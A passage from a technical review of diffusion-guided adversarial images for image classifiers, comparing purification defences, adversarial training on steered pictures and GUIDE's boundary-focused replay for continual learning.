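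The table lacks error rates for clean photographs, which makes some rows hard to interpret. PGD fools the AdvProp classifier 59.5% of the time, but in the same study, PGD images made with Inception-v3 fooled ordinary networks at most 26.5% of the time. Either the attacks used the AdvProp classifier's own gradients, or that classifier gets many clean photographs wrong. Voting over noisy copies also tends to reduce accuracy on clean photographs, so some of the successes in the row for that defence may be mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack.

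### Why the two purification tests disagree

Huang and Tang report that purification lowers AdvDiff's success rate by only 20.4 points, to 71.0%. In Collins and colleagues' test, the rate for plain guidance, their version of AdvDiff, fell from 99.6% to 35.0%.

Both teams also purified PGD images. PGD kept a success rate of 43.0% in one test and 21.9% in the other, a gap of about 21 points. The gap for AdvDiff is 36 points, so about 21 of those probably have little to do with diffusion. This split is rough, because percentages from different classifiers can't simply be added or subtracted. Huang and Tang may have added less noise during purification. Their PGD perturbations also seem to have been unusually large, and larger perturbations are harder to remove.

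That leaves about 15 points to be explained by differences between the attacks themselves. The timing of guidance is probably not the cause, because AdvDiff by default applies it only in about the last fifth of denoising, as Collins and colleagues did. The strength of guidance may matter more. They normalised the gradient and used a scale of 500, raised by 250 after each failure, so guidance stayed strong to the end, which could favour hidden perturbations. The published AdvDiff also adds the classifier's gradient to the starting noise between rounds, but their version does not. Any effect of that change that remains in the image has already survived a full run of denoising, so it should survive another.

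The diffusion models and classifiers may matter too. Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 against ResNet-50, while Huang and Tang measured the drop on Inception-v3 and ran ScoreAdv on a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. DiffPure usually relies on a model from the same family as ScoreAdv's, and a purifier may change pictures less when a similar model generated them. That can't fully explain the small drop if Huang and Tang ran AdvDiff with its published latent model, because AdvDiff's drop was nearly as small as ScoreAdv's (20.4 points against 18.7). Running both teams' pictures, clean photographs and unsteered pictures through the same purifier would settle most of these questions.

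### Training on steered pictures

Training a classifier on steered images might repair the weaknesses those images expose. Chen and colleagues tried this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using AdvDiffuser to generate attacks during training in place of the usual pixel perturbations. They trained one classifier on altered photographs, one on images made from scratch, and one on both.

They compared these with a classifier from ordinary adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under six attacks that AdvDiffuser's training did not use. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression stores, the perceptual attack limits the change as measured by LPIPS, and the warping attack moves pixels.

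| Test | Pixel perturbations | From scratch | Altered photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.2% | 61.2% | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| Largest pixel change 8 of 255 | 33.4% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 12.3% |
| Total (Euclidean) pixel change 1 | 38.6% | 25.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| JPEG | 6.4% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Recolouring | 38.0% | 34.4% | 39.0% | 35.0% |
| Perceptual | 0.0% | 30.2% | 35.6% | 30.6% |
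| Warping | 0.4% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their training gives some robustness to every kind of attack, and that training on pixel perturbations doesn't protect against new kinds. Results on the perceptual attack strongly support these conclusions, but results on the recolouring attack don't, because the ordinary adversarially trained classifier does about as well as theirs. Over the last four attacks, the classifier trained on pictures from scratch averages 22.3% and the ordinary one 11.2%. Nearly all the advantage of the classifier trained on altered photographs comes from the perceptual attack. Without that attack, it averages 14.5% and the ordinary one 14.9%.

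Training on pictures from scratch severely reduces accuracy on clean images, from the 94.7% that the same kind of network reaches after normal training to 61.2%. Compared with a classifier given ordinary adversarial training, this one is 11 points more accurate on the last four attacks and 29 points less accurate on clean images. It would be more accurate overall only if such attacks made up more than about 72% of the images it received.

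Wrong training labels may explain part of the loss, since a picture generated from scratch is more likely than an altered photograph to show a different class from its label. This fits the better clean accuracy of the classifier trained on altered photographs, though that could also be because those pictures are closer to the test images. A classifier trained on unsteered generated pictures would have been a useful control. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary diffusion pictures improved adversarial training, so it remains unclear whether steering adds any benefit of its own.

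### Replaying old classes near the decision boundary

Steered pictures have worked better for a different problem: a classifier tends to forget old classes when it learns new ones without seeing the old ones again. Generative replay mixes in pictures of the old classes from a diffusion model, so nobody has to store the original photographs. *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) steers these replayed pictures toward the classes the classifier is currently learning.

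The formula is close to adversarial guidance. Let $y$ be an old class and $y_{\text{new}}$ the new class that the current classifier $f$ finds most probable at that step:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,y)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}L\big(f(\hat x_0),y_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Denoising subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the loss gradient to that noise makes the new class more probable. The diffusion model $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ has trained only on the old classes, which guards against label flips because a model that has never trained on snowmobiles can hardly generate one. When the team steered fish toward "snowmobile", the model generated a fish against a snowy background. Such visible changes suggest that gradients from an ordinary classifier don't always produce hidden perturbations.

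The team generates these pictures while the classifier trains on them, so the steering follows the decision boundary as it moves. The classifier learns the classes in five groups, one per task, and the table gives its average accuracy over all classes after the last task. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Pictures of the old classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
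| Diffusion model, no steering | 59.0% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| GUIDE | 64.5% | 41.7% | 39.1% |
| All the real photographs | 86.4% | 73.1% | 50.6% |

On ImageNet-100, GUIDE closes more than half the gap between unsteered replay and real photographs. The average drop from a group's best accuracy to its final accuracy shrinks from 54.4 points to 27.6.

To check that the pictures lie near the boundary, Cywiński and colleagues moved each one a single small step toward a new class, along the sign of the gradient. This changed the classifier's prediction for 72.7% of GUIDE's pictures and 55.1% of unsteered ones. The current classifier still gave the old class an average probability of 61.6%, so the steering usually did not cause an error. A faint pixel pattern could produce the same numbers, in which case part of GUIDE's benefit may come from a mild form of adversarial training.

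With GUIDE, the classifier learns the newest classes slightly less well, and a guidance scale that is too high degrades the pictures and lowers accuracy on the old classes. Generating replay pictures takes a lot of computation even without steering, and GUIDE adds only a little more. A more basic limit is that the diffusion model also forgets. It trains on each new group together with pictures it generated earlier, which become less varied over time.

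### Steering toward difficulty in general

Would any difficult picture do as well? Cywiński and colleagues tried three other kinds of steering, again with five groups of classes:

| Steering | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| Toward the old class, using the previous classifier | 31.4% | 29.1% |
| Away from the old class, using the previous classifier | 28.4% | 12.6% |
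| Away from the old class, using the current classifier | 30.6% | 23.6% |
| Toward a new class, using the current classifier (GUIDE) | 41.7% | 39.1% |

Steering away from the old class, which should produce rare and difficult examples, helped little on CIFAR-100 and hurt performance on ImageNet-100 when the previous classifier supplied the gradient. Even steering toward easier, more typical images worked better. The images that helped were those the classifier could confuse with the classes it was learning.

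Cywiński and colleagues describe steering away as maximising the classifier's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, but their formula instead raises the loss for the old class. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 50%, whereas the loss keeps rising as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong answer. Steering by loss can therefore push a picture far past the boundary, as AdvDiff's untargeted version can. The poor results are evidence against steering by loss, and weaker evidence against steering toward uncertainty.

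### Real errors

Neither training study tested its classifiers on ImageNet-A or another collection of natural errors. AdvDiffuser's training used only CIFAR-10, and GUIDE's accuracy figures come from ordinary test images of the classes its classifier had learned. Gains against artificial attacks may not carry over to natural errors, since ordinary adversarial training made ResNet-50 slightly worse on ImageNet-A.

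A direct test would be to train one copy of a classifier on steered pictures of the ImageNet-A classes and another on the same number of unsteered ones, with people checking the labels. If the steered pictures contain the misleading cues that cause real errors, the copy trained on them should do better on ImageNet-A without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs.
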